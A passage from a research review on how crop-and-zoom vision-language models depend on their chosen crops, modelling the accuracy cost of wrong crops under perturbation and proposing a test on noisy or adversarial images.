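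On V\*, all nine models kept between 76% and 87% accuracy with black images, so the full view was enough for most questions. V\* is therefore a poor test of whether a model's answers depend on its crops. The same may be true of other benchmarks. *VisualNeedle* cites *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) as finding that corrupting the returned images barely affects the final answers on some of them. That earlier paper also sets a condition resembling sufficiency, which is that the crops should contain enough information for the right answer even without the written reasoning. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models on five benchmarks and found that models often request crops without using them, and that a minority of well-calibrated cases accounted for most of the accuracy gain.

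Even when a model needs its crops, finding the target may not be enough for it to answer correctly. At least one crop contained the whole target in 77.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 77.0% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini answered correctly in at most 72% of those runs and GPT-5.4 in at most 41%, assuming that all of their right answers came from them. GPT-5.4 found the target after 2.2 crops on average and then made almost ten more. Some crops that contained the target were probably too large to show it clearly, since a crop covering a quarter of the image would count.

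### What a wrong crop costs

These results bear on robustness because a perturbation could change which region the model crops. Let $p$ be the chance of a right crop, $a_+$ the accuracy after a right crop and $a_-$ the accuracy after a wrong one. Overall accuracy is

$$A=p\,a_+ + (1-p)\,a_-$$

If a perturbation affects only the choice of crop, it lowers $p$ without changing $a_+$ or $a_-$. Accuracy then falls by the drop in $p$ multiplied by $(a_+-a_-)$. The table shows this for three hypothetical models when a perturbation reduces the chance of choosing the right crop from 80% to 50%.

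| Invented example | After a right crop | After a wrong crop | Overall, clean | Overall, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the crop | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Trusts any crop | 95% | 15% | 79% | 55% |
| Checks the crop | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82.5% |

The first model loses no accuracy, but zooming doesn't make it more accurate either. It answers from the full image, so the crop doesn't protect it from noise there. The second is more accurate than the first on clean images but far less accurate after the perturbation. Relying on the crop helps this model only when at least 75% of its crops are right. The third loses much less accuracy than the second because it can detect a wrong crop and either zoom again or return to the full image.

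ViEBench gives rough values for two real models. On perception questions, DeepEyes was right 93% of the time after a right crop (41 of 44) and 68% after a wrong one (38 of 56). For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 95% and 36%. If these rates stayed fixed, an attack that reduced the share of right crops by 30 points would lower DeepEyes's accuracy by about 8 points and Qwen's by about 18, because Qwen's answers depend more on cropping the right region. These estimates may be too high, since questions that lead to wrong crops are probably harder.

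They could also be too low. The calculation assumes that the perturbation leaves the full view and the contents of the crop intact, but real noise could damage both. Recovery may also be harder than the third row suggests. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, FaithTwI zoomed again after 92% of wrong crops, but only the first crop was false and the image was clean. Real noise would still be in the image when the model chose its second crop, and could mislead it again.

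### The missing test with perturbed images

There seems to be no published test of crop-and-zoom models on noisy or adversarial images. FaithTwI reached 90.1% accuracy on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model it was built from, but the images were clean, so the result does not show that zooming makes a model robust. *VisualNeedle* comes closer to such a test by blurring the crops, but the full image stayed sharp and the blur appeared only after the model had chosen where to look.

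In the cropping experiments by Luo and colleagues, noise computed for the crop still fooled the classifiers, so cropping may not protect a model from attack. A crop-and-zoom model also gives an attacker another target, because it writes the coordinates of the box as text. An attacker with access to the weights could try to make the model write the wrong coordinates, just as Xu and colleagues made models give a chosen answer.

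A direct test would run each model on clean and perturbed versions of the same images, with and without zooming, and record how often the crop covers the evidence. The experimenter could then give the model the perturbed full view along with the correct crop, cut from the clean image. If the model then answered correctly, the error came from the choice of crop or from its contents. Cutting the same crop from the perturbed image would separate the two. If neither crop helped, the noise in the full view was probably enough to cause the error, or the model was not using the crop.
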